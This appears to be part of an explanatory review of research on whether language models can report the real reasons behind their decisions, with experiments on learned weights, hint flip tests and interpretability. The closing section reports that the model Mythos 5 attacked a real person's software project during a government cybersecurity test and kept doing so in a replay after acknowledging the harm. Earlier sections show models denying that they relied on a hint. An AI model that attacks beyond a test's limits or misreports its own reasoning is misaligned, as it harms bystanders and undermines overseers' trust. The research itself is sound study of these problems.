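P(the model chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ))).

If the weights are 3 for ceiling height and −1 for distance from a station, and A scores 0.4 higher than B on both, the weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, so the model should choose A about 69% of the time. A report of 60 for height and −20 for distance would be accurate, because only the proportions matter. Arbitrary weights make the best test because a model that had learned ordinary preferences could give a good answer by describing what most people want, without using any information about its own choices.

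Plunkett and colleagues found that the models could accurately report their learned weights. Further training on explaining their decisions made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to complex decisions that the researchers had not trained the models to make.

This does not contradict the hiring results, because Plunkett and colleagues asked directly about the attributes in the decision, while the hiring prompts did not specify which reasons to give. The hiring experiments did not test whether a model would report a weight for race if asked, or deny using race because its instructions forbade it. A weight also describes a pattern across many decisions, so a model that reports the weight accurately may still explain individual decisions inaccurately.

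### Changing the stated weights

When nobody knows the true weights, a tester might try changing the ones that the model reports. Chen, Ko and colleagues developed a method for this, called LAMP, which needs only the model's text. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model to classify a text, give a probability, and list the factors behind its decision with a weight for each.
2. Change each weight by a small random percentage.
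3. Give the model the same text and factors with the new weights, and ask for a new probability.
4. Repeat this many times, and fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

A large coefficient means the probability responds strongly to the stated weight of that factor. Chen, Ko and colleagues used the method on texts including film reviews, harmful messages and medical cases. They say the method measures consistency and does not show whether the stated factors caused the original decision.

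Changing the weights that a language model reports does not show which features it relied on. Suppose a hiring model lists experience and education as its factors but also uses the applicant's name. Changing the two listed weights would move the probability in an orderly way without revealing that the model uses the name. A model might also follow the new weights simply because they appear in the prompt, even if it had invented the original ones. To test reliance on experience, the tester has to change the experience on the résumé.

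### Training a model to predict the effect of a hint

Li and colleagues trained models to give better explanations, using the results of flip tests as the correct explanations. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added a hint that named one of the four options at random. For each question, they ran the target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without the hint. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B, the explainer, to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be. They arranged the prompts so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

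To find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, the paper trained another model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same task. The paper also had Qwen3-8B make the predictions without any training.

In a separate task, the explainers had to predict the results of activation patching, such as whether copying part of the target's internal state from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" would change its answer, and to what. The scores, out of 100, were:

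| Explainer for Qwen3-8B | Hint: does the answer change? | Hint: what is the answer? | Patching: does the answer change? | Patching: what is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 87.0 | 90.6 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 70.5 | 71.6 | 73.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 44.4 | 35.3 | 24.4 | 18.8 |

Li and colleagues score predictions of whether the answer changes by averaging two F1 scores, one for changed answers and one for unchanged answers. The F1 score for changed answers combines the share of predicted changes that are real with the share of real changes that the explainer predicts. If half of the answers change, random guessing scores 50, and always predicting "no change" scores 33.

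Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although the hint changed about half of the answers. It predicted the answer correctly in 96.4% of the cases where the hint made no difference, but in only 10.3% of the cases where it did. Most of its errors were therefore failures to report that it relied on the hint. Training greatly reduced these errors, so the model's original denials did not come from a fixed inability to predict the hint's effect.

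### Whether a model has special access to itself

Trained Qwen3-8B scored 16.5 points higher than trained Llama-3.1-8B at explaining whether the hint changes Qwen3-8B's answer. Li and colleagues call this advantage "privileged access". However, an explainer can have this advantage without any access to how the hint affects the target's calculation. The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint. A copy of the target can use its own answer to the question, which will usually be the same, while a different model has to learn where the target's answers differ from its own.

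Another of their experiments suggests that similarity matters more than identity. They trained several models to describe which inputs activate particular directions in the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model graded descriptions of directions that the explainers had not seen in training. The researchers also tested whether the explainers' descriptions of whole internal states predicted where those states would be active, and measured this by correlation:

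| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Grade for descriptions, out of 100 | Correlation for whole internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a much larger relative) | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B (a different family) | 70.3 | 0.21 |

The close relative did as well as the model itself, and the larger relative did worse despite being more capable. Part of the reason is that the larger relative and Qwen3-8B represent information in a different number of dimensions than the target, so they needed an extra step to translate its internal states. The hint experiment used only text and did not need this step.

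In all of these experiments, training changes the explainer's weights while the target's stay the same, so the explainer is not strictly explaining itself. Li and colleagues chose this arrangement because users want explanations of the original model. A company could use it by keeping a trained copy alongside the model that makes the decisions.

For a cue as simple as a hint, the copy has little advantage over a flip test. The user has to name the cue in the question either way, and running the original model again without the hint gives the actual result, which the copy can only predict. Trained explanations would be more useful for cues that nobody can cleanly remove, such as an applicant's writing style, but the hint experiment does not show that the training carries over to them. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

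### A fact that a model recognises but does not act on

A model can also state a fact correctly when asked, yet make a decision that does not reflect it. In July 2026, Anthropic's language model Mythos 5 attempted to attack a real person's software project during a cybersecurity test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which reports that no harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue its task in some runs and asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test in others.

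With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But the edits did not lower its attack rate, and it attacked in every run even with all 16 edits. The summary could still affect its behaviour, since Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack.

According to the flip test, the model's decision to attack in this situation did not depend on whether the target was real. The test recorded only whether the model attacked, so it could have missed a slight reluctance. The correct answers show that the model could work out the consequences of an attack when asked, but not that it had done so during the task.
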